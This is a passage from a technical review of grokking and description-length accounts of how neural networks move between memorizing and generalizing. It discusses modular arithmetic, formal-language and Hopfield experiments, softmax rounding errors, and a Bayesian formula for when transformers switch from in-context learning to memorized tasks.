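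Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text and checked whether the models could continue it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets reproduced every training text. Those trained on large datasets reproduced training texts hardly more often than unseen ones, so their remaining ability to do so came from generalization. Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking usually means a delayed change within a single training run.

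### The cost threshold and the capacity threshold

Varma and colleagues study the amount of data at which the rule becomes more efficient than the table, while Morris and colleagues study the amount at which the table no longer fits in the network.

The mod 113 network's capacity is far above its cost threshold. The network has about 226,000 weights, based on the layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 814,000 bits, or about 119,000 answers. The complete addition table has only 12,769 answers, so the network can never run out of room on this task, and a lack of room cannot be why it switches to the rule. Its cost threshold, judging by ungrokking, is about 1,000 answers or fewer.

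As the number of answers grows, the rule should generally take fewer bits than the table before the table stops fitting in the network. If the rule takes C bits, the network can hold B bits, and each answer in the table takes 6.82 bits, these thresholds are at C/6.82 and B/6.82 answers respectively. The network can hold the rule only if B is at least C, so the first threshold can't come after the second, provided that the network stores both equally efficiently. Between the two thresholds, either solution fits, and the outcome depends on which one training favours.

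In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether capacity predicts where grokking begins. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. When trained on random labels, these networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, much less than the language models of Morris and colleagues did, so capacity per parameter varies with the task and training method. Even at this lower value, the mod 113 addition network could store about 26,000 answers, twice as many as the full table contains.

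For division modulo 113, the training labels take about 43,300 bits to store, which would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that got nearly all the training and test answers right were slightly smaller than this, so they had learned something more compact than the labels. Larger networks, with more than enough room to store the labels, still generalized without delay. If capacity determined when grokking begins, they should have memorized first and generalized later.

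Grokking began only in larger networks, near the size at which memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Song and Ye found that memorizing random labels took about 12.1 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels fill, or 37 epochs when they fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. The same data fills more of a smaller network's capacity, so small networks take so long to memorize that they learn the rule first.

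Across ten prime moduli, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. But it was typically 48% higher than that size, and the error changed with the task and training settings. Song and Ye extrapolated their formulas to predict that above a modulus of about 168, networks of any size would fail to grok consistently, because generalizing would always be faster. They still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

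### Results that conflict with a fixed threshold

Two studies appear to contradict the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical size. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), 7,560 runs used the same 368 training pairs for addition modulo 23. The runs memorized, grokked, forgot the training data or never fitted it, depending on the learning rate and weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0, below which networks supposedly don't generalize however long they train.

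That boundary does not hold in other set-ups. Nanda and colleagues observed grokking at a weight decay of 0.3. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 97 generalized even without weight decay. Some of them took more than 500,000 steps, while networks with weight decay took fewer than 6,000. Weak weight decay may therefore delay the switch rather than prevent it. Varma and colleagues' prediction is about the final state, and they tested it by starting from networks that had already learned the rule.

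*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also fits a formula in which the time to grok is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −2.04, so doubling the data would cut the time to about a quarter. The formula gives a finite time for any amount of data, so it has no critical size. Varma and colleagues, by contrast, describe the time to grok as rising super-exponentially as the data set shrinks, which would look like a threshold in runs of limited length.

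Networks can also lose the rule without any change in the data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay stopped generalizing after about 10 million steps on their original training set. The efficiency theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has some other effect that favours efficient circuits.

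Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the critical training set size at about 25% of the pairs for modular addition and subtraction. Networks trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 107, about 2,290, did not generalize within 30,000 epochs. They did generalize when they were also trained to match the output probabilities of a network that had grokked the same operation modulo 113. This happened even without weight decay and while the parameter norm was rising, so Singh and colleagues reject explanations based on a shrinking norm.

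The result is less of a problem for the code-length account, because the grokked network supplies information about the rule, which leaves less to describe. The rising norm doesn't refute the efficiency theory. That theory compares norms at equal logits, and without weight decay the logits can keep growing too. The 25% figure is also specific to these runs, since one of Varma and colleagues' networks eventually generalized from 12% of the pairs.

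More data doesn't always speed up generalization. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to write out the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two short strings of DNA letters. The networks generalized in the fewest training updates at an intermediate data set size. With more data than that, they took longer to get both the training and the test tables right.

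So and colleagues also gave each table four random bits that the network could only memorize. On large training sets, it got the tables right before it got the bits right, even though the tables were much longer. It therefore learned the rule before it had finished memorizing, unlike a network that groks, which memorizes first. Further experiments on cellular automata suggested that the slowdown occurs because small samples contain chance imbalances that make some rules easier to find, and these imbalances fade as the sample grows. With three-digit multiplication, however, more data caused no clear slowdown.

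## Does ordinary training look for the shortest code?

Ordinary training does not, in general, look for the shortest code. It minimizes the loss, which is the length of the second part of a two-part code, but it has no term for the length of the first part and at most penalizes the size of the weights. The network may therefore fail to learn a rule that gives the shortest total description. The rule may not be the minimum of the training objective. Even if it is, gradient descent may never reach it, or may reach it only after a delay that code length doesn't determine. Experiments have found examples of each case.

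### Is the rule the best solution under the training objective?

One way to find out is to build a network that computes the rule exactly and check whether it scores better on the objective than the networks that training produces. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) did this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* for strings of n a's followed by n b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol, so it needs to count. They used a small LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next, and set its weights by hand. The memory goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, which makes the network's predictions correct for any n.

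The network's code length includes the bits needed to encode each weight as a fraction, with a sign, numerator and denominator. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, because the digits are preceded by k ones and a zero that mark how many follow. The weight 2/5 thus takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits, and so does 1/10. The weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57 bits, even though a penalty on squared weights would be about 20 times smaller for it than for 1/10.

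The researchers also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. Some runs penalized the sum of the absolute weights (L1) or the sum of the squared weights (L2). The network with the lowest loss on held-out strings had trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it began accepting strings with one b too few. The table compares this network with the hand-built one under each objective, using the lowest value found near each network.

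| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per symbol | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss + 0.1 × L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss + 0.1 × L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Loss + code length of the weights | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The hand-built network does badly under the L1 and L2 penalties because it uses weights of 127 and 254 to switch parts of the LSTM fully on or off. A single weight of 127 adds about 1,600 to the third objective but takes only 19 bits in the fraction code. The last objective uses the average loss instead of the total, so it is not a complete two-part code. Using the total would make little difference here, because the two networks' total losses over the roughly 5,400 training symbols differ by less than 10 bits, while the code lengths of their weights differ by almost 2,000 bits.

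The exact rule does not minimize the unpenalized loss either. Another trained network reached a lower loss, 0.357, but had worse test accuracy. A random sample of strings never has exactly the frequencies of the grammar that generated it, so a network can lower its training loss by fitting the chance deviations.

Lan and colleagues then moved the weights of the hand-built network in two random directions and plotted each objective. Only the description-length objective had its lowest point exactly at the hand-built network. This test is easy for that objective to pass, because almost any random change turns a whole number such as 127 into a fraction with a much longer code.

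### Searching from a correct solution

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, using a search that could change the whole network. They started with recurrent networks that solve six tasks. Some were built by hand, and others came from *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), which trained networks to minimize description length and proved that they work on inputs of any length. The researchers put each correct network into a population of random ones. A genetic algorithm then copied and mutated the networks for up to 25,000 generations, keeping those that scored better on a given objective. The table shows how far the winning network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

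| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one type | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two types | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested addition formulas | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

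The test sets are finite, so a score can fall slightly below the optimum. Under the other objectives, the search replaced the correct networks with larger ones that fitted the training strings better. For the fragment of English, the correct network takes 870 bits. The search without a penalty ended at 2,625 bits, even though the researchers had capped the length at three times that of the correct network. The search with the description-length objective ended at 414 bits.

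Perfect solutions did not win over approximations on every task, although the abstract describes the result that way. The 414-bit network for English gave a probability of zero to a symbol that the grammar allows. For two types of brackets, the winning network takes 327 bits and predicts slightly worse than the correct network, which a later run shortened to 490 bits. On about 500 training strings, the correct network's better predictions save only 9 bits. At that rate, its total would be shorter only after about 9,300 strings. The search followed the MDL criterion, under which an approximation wins when there is too little data to justify the full rule.

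When the search could change only weights and biases, the description-length objective stayed within 0.8% of the optimum. The other objectives stayed within 1.3% on the three simplest tasks, so much of their earlier difficulty on those tasks came from adding units and connections. On the harder tasks, their gaps from the optimum still reached 39%.

Gradient descent cannot minimize the fraction code, because the code length jumps up and down as a weight changes and has no useful slope. Abudy and colleagues could therefore use gradient descent only with the L1 penalty, the L2 penalty or no penalty. They started from correct weights on the three simplest tasks, and the test loss got worse in all nine runs. Without a penalty, it worsened only slightly. On the first task, the gap rose from 0.1% to 0.2% and the training loss fell by about 3 bits, but the code for the weights grew from 274 to 5,524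 bits.

Most of that growth may mean little, since the fraction code also counts digits that don't affect the predictions. A code that rounds the weights as far as the loss allows might describe the network almost as briefly as before. The runs used only one random seed and one penalty strength, but they do show that the exact rule was not a stable minimum of any of these objectives.

Abudy and colleagues argue that when gradient descent generalizes, the reason may be that it only partially minimizes the wrong objective. That argument is stronger for tasks with random outcomes than for modular addition, where the rule determines every answer and so leaves no chance deviations to fit. In the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, networks trained with ordinary weight decay kept the rule only when they had enough data. The usual objective can therefore favour the rule on some tasks,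 even though it doesn't measure code length.

### Choosing which memories to store

A description-length objective can also determine how large a lookup table should be. *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applies this objective to Hopfield networks, which store patterns and respond to an input by retrieving a similar one. Such a network can generalize if it stores a typical example of each category, but standard training encourages it to store every example it has seen.

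The researchers drew each digit from 0 to 9 as a 9 × 9 image and created up to 30 noisy copies of it. In the simplest version of their code, a stored image takes 81 bits, one for each pixel. Each training image takes enough bits to identify the closest stored image, plus 7 bits for each pixel that differs from it, which is enough to pick out one of 81 pixels.

Suppose there are 30 copies of each of the ten digits, and each copy has three wrong pixels. Storing all 300 images takes 24,300 bits, plus 9 bits per image to identify it, or 27,000 in total. Storing only the ten clean digits takes 810 bits. Identifying the correct digit for each copy takes 4 × 300 = 1,200 bits, and correcting the wrong pixels takes 21 × 300 = 6,300, which makes 8,310 in total. The clean digits give the shorter code even though none of them needs to be in the training set.

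To find the best set of memories, the researchers used simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse solutions less and less often as it runs. The search could remove a memory, add a training image, alter some pixels or merge two memories into their average. In most conditions, it ended with as many memories as there were digits. In one run with all ten digits, the memories matched the originals except for two grey pixels. Networks with room for every training image instead memorized the noisy copies closely. They recovered the digits when the researchers limited them in advance to one memory per digit, so they could store typical examples, but nothing in their training favored this without the limit.

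The count was less accurate with heavy noise and many copies. Under this code, correcting an image that differs from every memory in 12 pixels takes 84 bits, so the image can be worth storing separately. When the researchers removed copies that looked more like a different digit than like their own, the number of memories matched the number of digits more closely. The code also has no short way to describe an image as a shifted or rotated version of a stored one, so it would store each version as a new pattern or list its differences pixel by pixel.

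### A shorter code that training did not find

Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* builds one for transformers, using noisy weights and an adaptive prior that is a mixture of bell curves.

As the transformer gets more layers and room for longer inputs, the minimum of this objective is guaranteed to come within a constant of the shortest two-part code that any computable model could give. The constant doesn't depend on the data. The proof uses a transformer whose layers run a program written in extra symbols placed before the input. Each program bit is a weight of 1 or −1, and the prior has equal peaks at these two values, so each takes one bit to send. Positions that the program doesn't use take no bits, because their values don't matter. All the layers share the same weights, so a longer computation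 doesn't lengthen the code. A program of 100 bits therefore takes 100 bits plus a fixed amount for the interpreter, whether the transformer has room for 1,000 program bits or a million.

The codes that match ordinary training lack these properties. With the single bell curve that corresponds to weight decay, each program bit takes more than one bit to encode. Unused positions also add to the length, as does each extra layer if the layers don't share weights. So the bound on the code length grows with the size of the network even when the network computes the same function.

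The guarantee applies only to the minimum of the objective, and the researchers tested whether training reaches it. They used the parity task, which is to decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained 42-layer transformers on 100,000 sequences of up to 20 digits and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40. For comparison, they compiled a simple program into the weights of another transformer. The program reads one digit per layer and flips its answer whenever that digit is a one.

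| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Sending the labels outright takes about 100,000 bits, at one bit each. The compiled network needs less than a hundredth of that, while the network that started from random weights needs 28 times as many bits as the plain list. Both minimized the same objective, and the compiled network's value was thousands of times lower. The objective therefore favored the right solution, but gradient descent from random weights did not find it in 50,000 steps.

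The researchers found one likely cause in a simpler experiment, where a small network had to learn to copy its input. The prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, whereas the hand-set solution had several narrow ones. If half the weights are near 1 and half near −1, two narrow peaks can shorten the code to about one bit per weight, compared with 4 bits for the single bell curve in the earlier example. A broad prior does less to pull the weights toward a few values, and narrow peaks don't shorten the code while the weights are spread out. Better optimization might avoid this problem. The parity network is also small, so it is a weak test of a guarantee about very large networks.

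### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay has been the usual explanation for why a network moves from a table to a rule, but some networks grok without it. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the addition table modulo 23. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and squared error instead of cross-entropy. The network grokked while the norm of its weights rose, whereas earlier explanations had relied on a falling norm.

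Their explanation depends on how much training changes a network's features, the quantities its hidden units compute from the input. In *lazy* training, the weights move so little that the features hardly change, and the network only learns to combine them differently. It can fit the training data this way, but it generalizes badly if the initial features don't suit the task. In *rich* training, the features change too. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network groks when its training starts lazy and becomes rich only after the network has fitted its training set.

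They analysed a task in which the network has to learn the square of one hidden combination of D input numbers. With fixed features, it needs on the order of D² examples, but with learned features, on the order of D can be enough. For D = 100, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100. Grokking is possible between these two amounts, where the network has enough data to learn the rule only if its features change.

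Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α and adjusting the learning rate to match. With a large α, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the network can fit the data without changing its features. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. The method also worked on the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues and on a network trained on handwritten digits. Large initial weights had the same effect as a large α, which may be why earlier studies linked grokking to the weight norm. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization.

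The length of the delay can change from zero to thousands of steps even when the task and training set stay the same, which also fixes the arithmetic rule and the number of facts to store. Code length therefore cannot by itself determine when the network reaches a solution, though it might still determine which solution the network ends up with. Kumar and colleagues don't predict the timing exactly either, or the amount of data at which grokking starts.

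They are also compatible with weight decay pushing a network out of lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that fits the data and a slow phase that moves towards the solution associated with rich training. In this account, weight decay triggers or speeds up the transition, which otherwise tends to happen much later and more gradually.

### When rounding errors stop training

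Without weight decay, most networks trained with cross-entropy on small parts of a modular table never generalize. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these failures to rounding errors. A network usually turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Computers usually store these numbers with 24 binary digits of precision. For modulus 113, if the correct answer's score is about 22 higher than all the others, the exponentials of the 112 wrong answers are together too small to change the sum. The correct answer's computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the example no longer provides a gradient that would raise the correct score.

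In networks with two hidden layers, test accuracy sometimes began to rise and then stopped when numerical errors affected a large share of the examples. With more precise numbers, accuracy kept rising for longer. On smaller training sets, the errors appeared before test accuracy began to rise.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. For a score x, the function is x + 1 if x is zero or more and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. For scores of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 2 × 10^17, while the new values, 21 and 1/21, differ by a factor of 441. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs had stayed at chance level with the ordinary softmax. With this change alone, they grokked without any regularization, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. Grokking in this setting therefore requires neither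 weight decay nor a shrinking weight norm.

The scores grow so large because raising them keeps lowering the loss even after all the training answers are correct. In many networks, the easiest way to raise them is to scale up the weights. After the networks had fitted their training data, the updates to their output layers pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

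A modified optimizer removes this component. If θ is the vector of weights and g the gradient, it uses

g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ,

which is the part of g at right angles to the weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorizing the training set and without weight decay.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that the main roles of weight decay in grokking are to prevent rounding errors and stop the weights from just scaling up. On this view, the delay ends when further scaling would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so only other changes to the weights can lower their total. This can also explain why Kumar and colleagues did not need weight decay. They used the squared error, which counts scores that are too large as errors, so scaling up doesn't keep reducing the loss. But networks with more than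 one hidden layer did not generalize under the squared error in these settings, so something else must be preventing them from generalizing.

The way the inputs are written also matters. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of a separate input, training and test accuracy rose together. It isn't obvious why this would shorten the rule, since the network has to decode arbitrary patterns first. They attribute the result to the training pairs becoming harder to memorize.

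These results don't establish what the weight norm does in general. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between the norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

### Could training favour short codes in another way?

Defenders of the code-length account can reply that, besides weight decay, the architecture, the initial weights and gradient descent itself might favour simple solutions. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022), for example, does not directly try to shorten the code for its model, and cites research on such *implicit regularization* as a reason training may find simple models anyway.

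There is a specific version of this reply for the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied. They cite a 2020 proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li about networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^L, where L is the number of layers. Once such a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent tends to increase

margin / (parameter norm)^L,

where the margin is the smallest lead that a correct answer has over its nearest rival. Scaling the weights up or down doesn't affect this ratio. Suppose two solutions with two layers both have a margin of 18, one with a norm of 3 and the other with a norm of 6. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the first is favoured even if both norms keep growing. This is close to the idea of circuit efficiency, and under the code that matches weight decay, the first solution is also the shorter one at equal margin. A rising norm is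 therefore compatible with a preference for solutions that need little norm for a given margin.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a network will find the largest possible ratio, and rounding errors can stop the process early. The proof also concerns the norm, which is only one way to measure length. The networks that lost their ability to generalize after 10 million steps without weight decay are another reason for caution.

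Without more detail, the reply is hard to refute. If a network ends up with a rule, one can always say that some feature of training favoured short codes, and if it ends up with a table, one can say that the table was shorter under some other code. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the code before the experiment and use it to measure both solutions at the same training loss. The code should ignore digits that don't affect the predictions, or the results will be as hard to interpret as the growth from 274 to 5,524 bits in the formal-language experiments.

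A useful experiment would repeat the ungrokking test without weight decay, using the slower-growing replacement for the softmax to prevent rounding errors. Networks that have already learned modular addition would continue training on subsets of different sizes. If training favours the shorter code, they should switch to memorized answers on subsets below the measured crossover and keep the rule on larger ones. The runs would need to be long, since a weak preference could take millions of steps to have an effect. A matching set of networks should start from memorized answers, because a network may keep the rule only if nothing in training pushes it to change. If both sets end with memorized answers below the crossover and the rule above it, that would be good evidence that training favours short codes. If each set keeps the solution it started with, the starting point matters more than code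 length.

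## Why do transformers generalize first and memorize later when training tasks repeat?

Transformers often generalize first because the generalizing predictor is simpler. They memorize later because the memorizing predictor has a slightly lower loss on the training tasks, and this advantage adds up as the tasks repeat. Wurgaft and colleagues turned this explanation into a formula with three fitted numbers, which closely matches the behaviour of transformers on three kinds of task. For this match, they had to scale down both the code lengths and the evidence from the data, so their results support a trade-off between loss and complexity, but not the literal two-part code.

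The formula connects two earlier findings. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a task-diversity threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training functions for transformers that learned linear regression. Training on more sequences moved the networks towards the memorizing predictor below the threshold and towards the generalizing one above it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that in-context learning can emerge and then disappear. Its transformers learned to read an image's label from examples in the input, but with much longer training they came to rely on labels stored in the weights, while the training loss kept falling.

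### Predicting the next ball from an urn

The simplest task that Wurgaft and colleagues use has D urns, each with its own fixed mixture of m types of ball. They choose the mixtures uniformly at random before training. Each training sequence lists balls drawn with replacement from one urn. The transformer has to predict each ball from the ones before it, without being told which urn they came from.

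The memorizing predictor knows the mixtures of all D urns. It calculates how probable each urn is given the draws so far, then averages their mixtures:

P(next ball is type k) = sum over all urns of P(urn | draws) × (share of type k in that urn).

The generalizing predictor knows only that all mixtures were equally likely at the start. If n_k of the n balls so far are of type k, its prediction is

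P(next ball is type k) = (n_k + 1)/(n + m).

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026), which studies the same task, gives this form. In their appendix, Wurgaft and colleagues divide by n alone, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.

Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red. After the draws red, red, blue, the memorizing predictor gives the first urn a probability of 72%, so it gives red a probability of 0.70 on the next draw. The generalizing predictor gives red (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60. Now suppose the draws come from a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, and 50 of the first 100 draws are red. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 20% urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.20. The generalizing predictor gives the correct value of 0.50.

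As with the linear functions, the memorizing predictor does better on the training tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen show that it can identify the right urn after a number of draws that grows only as log D, after which its remaining error shrinks exponentially. The generalizing predictor still has an average excess loss of about (m − 1)/2n nats on the next ball after n draws, when n is large. With 8 types of ball and 128 draws, this is 0.027 nats.

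### Regression and classification

In the regression task, the memorizing predictor averages the D training functions, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²). Here S is the sum of the function's squared errors on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. For functions with a single coefficient, it estimates the slope as

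Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2.1) and (2, 3.9), and σ² is 1/32. Ridge regression gives a slope of 1.97. If the only training functions have slopes of 1.5 and 3, the memorizing predictor puts practically all the weight on 1.5, because the squared errors for that slope add up to 1.17, compared with 5.22 for a slope of 3.

In the classification task, each of the D tasks is an item, a list of random numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. The input lists noisy copies of several items with their labels, then ends with another noisy copy of one of these items, which the network has to label. The memorizing predictor compares this last copy with all D items in the training set and ignores the rest of the input. The generalizing predictor compares it with the earlier copies in the input and uses the label of the ones it most resembles, which also works for items that never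 appeared in training.

To track which predictor a network resembles, Wurgaft and colleagues measure the distance d between its predictions and those of each predictor. For the urn and classification tasks, they use the KL divergence averaged over both directions, and for regression the squared difference. If h is the network, M the memorizing predictor and G the generalizing one, the *relative distance* is

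½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

The relative distance is 0 if the network behaves exactly like G and 1 if it behaves exactly like M. For example, if the network is 0.3 from G and 0.1 from M, and the two predictors are 0.4 apart, the relative distance is 0.75. A network equally far from G and M has a relative distance of 0.5, even if its predictions look nothing like a mixture of theirs. The measure is therefore informative only when the network's behaviour lies roughly between the two predictors, which it did in these experiments except early in training.

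For each combination of settings, the researchers trained 11 transformers with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps (6.4 million sequences on the urn task). With few tasks, the networks memorized almost immediately. With an intermediate number, they first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved to the memorizing one. With many tasks, they often still generalized well at the end of training.

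### The odds of memorizing

Wurgaft and colleagues explain these changes with *rational analysis*, a method from cognitive science for working out what an ideal learner would do under given limits. Their ideal learner treats M and G as competing hypotheses about the training data. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds of M over G are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability M assigns to the data to the probability G assigns to it.

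The prior favours simple predictors. A predictor with Kolmogorov complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β is a fitted exponent. If β is 1, this prior corresponds to the two-part code. If β is below 1, the penalty grows more slowly as K increases. Suppose M takes 8,192 bits and G takes 2,000. With β = 1, the difference is 6,192 bits, but with β = 0.5, the scaled lengths are 90.5 and 44.7, so the difference is only 45.8.

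The evidence from the data comes from the difference in loss. Let ΔL be the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M, in nats. If the learner made full use of N training sequences, they would add N × ΔL to the log odds in favour of M. But neural networks learn less and less from each further update. In many experiments, the loss after n updates exceeds its final value by about A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding up these amounts over N updates gives approximately

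A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

for α between 0 and 1. Dividing by a reference loss turns this into an effective number of updates, γN^(1−α), where γ combines all the constants, including the effect of the batch size. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, 10,000 updates count as 100, and a million count as 1,000.

The log odds of memorizing are then

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) × ln 2.

The first term grows during training. The second is fixed for a given set of tasks, but it increases with D because the table gets longer. The network's predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with M weighted by 1/(1 + e^(−η)). This weight is 5% at η = −3, 50% at η = 0 and 95% at η = 3. In the urn example, where M gives red a probability of 0.70 and G gives 0.60, a network with η = 0 should give 0.65.

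With α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 1, the formula becomes

η = N × ΔL − (K_M − K_G) × ln 2.

In bits, and with the terms regrouped, this is

(K_G + N × loss of G) − (K_M + N × loss of M).

These are the two totals compared earlier for tasks that repeat, so in this special case η is positive exactly when memorizing gives the shorter message. The fitted version has the same form but changes the weights on model bits and data bits.

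The derivation is loose in taking the reference loss to be the loss of the predictor in question. But if M and G each used their own loss, the effective number of updates multiplied by that loss would be the same for both, and ΔL would drop out of the formula. The fits avoid this by using the same γ for both predictors and every D, so the formula is better seen as a plausible assumption than as a consequence of how networks learn.

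### When does the switch come?

The predictors have equal weight when η = 0. Writing ΔK for the whole complexity term, (K_M^β − K_G^β) × ln 2, and solving for N gives

N* = [ΔK / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The table uses invented gaps and γ = 1 to show how strongly α affects the result.

| Complexity gap ΔK | Loss gap ΔL | N* if α = 0 | N* if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million |
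| 200 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 400 million |
| 100 | 0.005 | 20,000 | 400 million |
| 200 | 0.005 | 40,000 | 1.6 billion |

With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity gap quadruples the switching time, and so does halving the loss gap. Adding tasks usually widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap. If M and G became indistinguishable on the training tasks, the loss gap ΔL would be zero and the switch would never happen.

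Wurgaft and colleagues used this formula to predict the faster-than-proportional growth in switching times mentioned earlier, but the prediction doesn't hold for every choice of parameters. If the table's length is proportional to D and far greater than K_G, and the loss gap stays the same, N* is proportional to D^(β/(1−α)). When α and β are both 0.5, doubling the number of tasks only doubles the switching time, so any faster growth would have to come from a shrinking loss gap.

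To test the prediction, they extended training on the urn task to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The formula closely matched the measured switching times for up to 128 urns, but the two longest runs moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

Under this account, a task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the switch would take longer than the experiment lasts. Raventós and colleagues argue instead that the threshold marks a real change in how networks learn. In small transformers trained on up to about 1,000 functions, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression was proportional to D^0.47, where D is the number of functions, so quadrupling D roughly doubled it. Above that number of functions, the relation broke down, and the networks were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. Training for four times as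 long also did not move the threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe their results as a refutation. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 functions, the relative distance kept rising towards M while the networks got closer to G. This can happen when a network approaches both predictors but approaches M faster. Suppose M and G are 0.4 apart, and a network moves from 0.30 to 0.25 away from G and from 0.50 to 0.35 away from M. It is now closer to G, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.38.

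The two groups are measuring different things, so their observations can both be correct. The runs with 256 and 512 functions were also far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported, which were above 2,048 functions even for their small transformers. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that longer training would eventually turn the networks away from G at every number of tasks they tried. The slow progress of their longest urn runs is a reason to be cautious about that extrapolation.

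### Fitting the formula to transformers

The researchers could calculate the losses of M and G directly, but they had to estimate K. For each predictor, they bundled its Python code with any table of numbers it needs, such as the mixtures of all the urns. They removed comments and unnecessary spaces from the code and replaced the table's numbers with the differences between successive entries. They compressed the bundle with four standard programs and used the smallest compressed size, in bits, as the estimate of K. They left out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors use, because it would add the same amount to each.

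This gives an upper bound on the complexity of a Python program, not the length of a description of the transformer's weights. The bound also depends on the number format. If the numbers in the table are close to random, storing each with 64 bits instead of 32 could nearly double the estimate for M and leave G unchanged, even if the extra digits had no noticeable effect on the predictions. The fitted β partly compensates for choices like this.

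Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ separately for each of 72 maps. Each map covers 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks and many checkpoints from each run. They used 80% of the points on each map for fitting and the rest for testing. An earlier method, which chooses the mixture of predictors separately at every point, would often need more than 900 parameters per map instead of three.

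| Task | Match with the transformers' predictions | Correlation with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | mean rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
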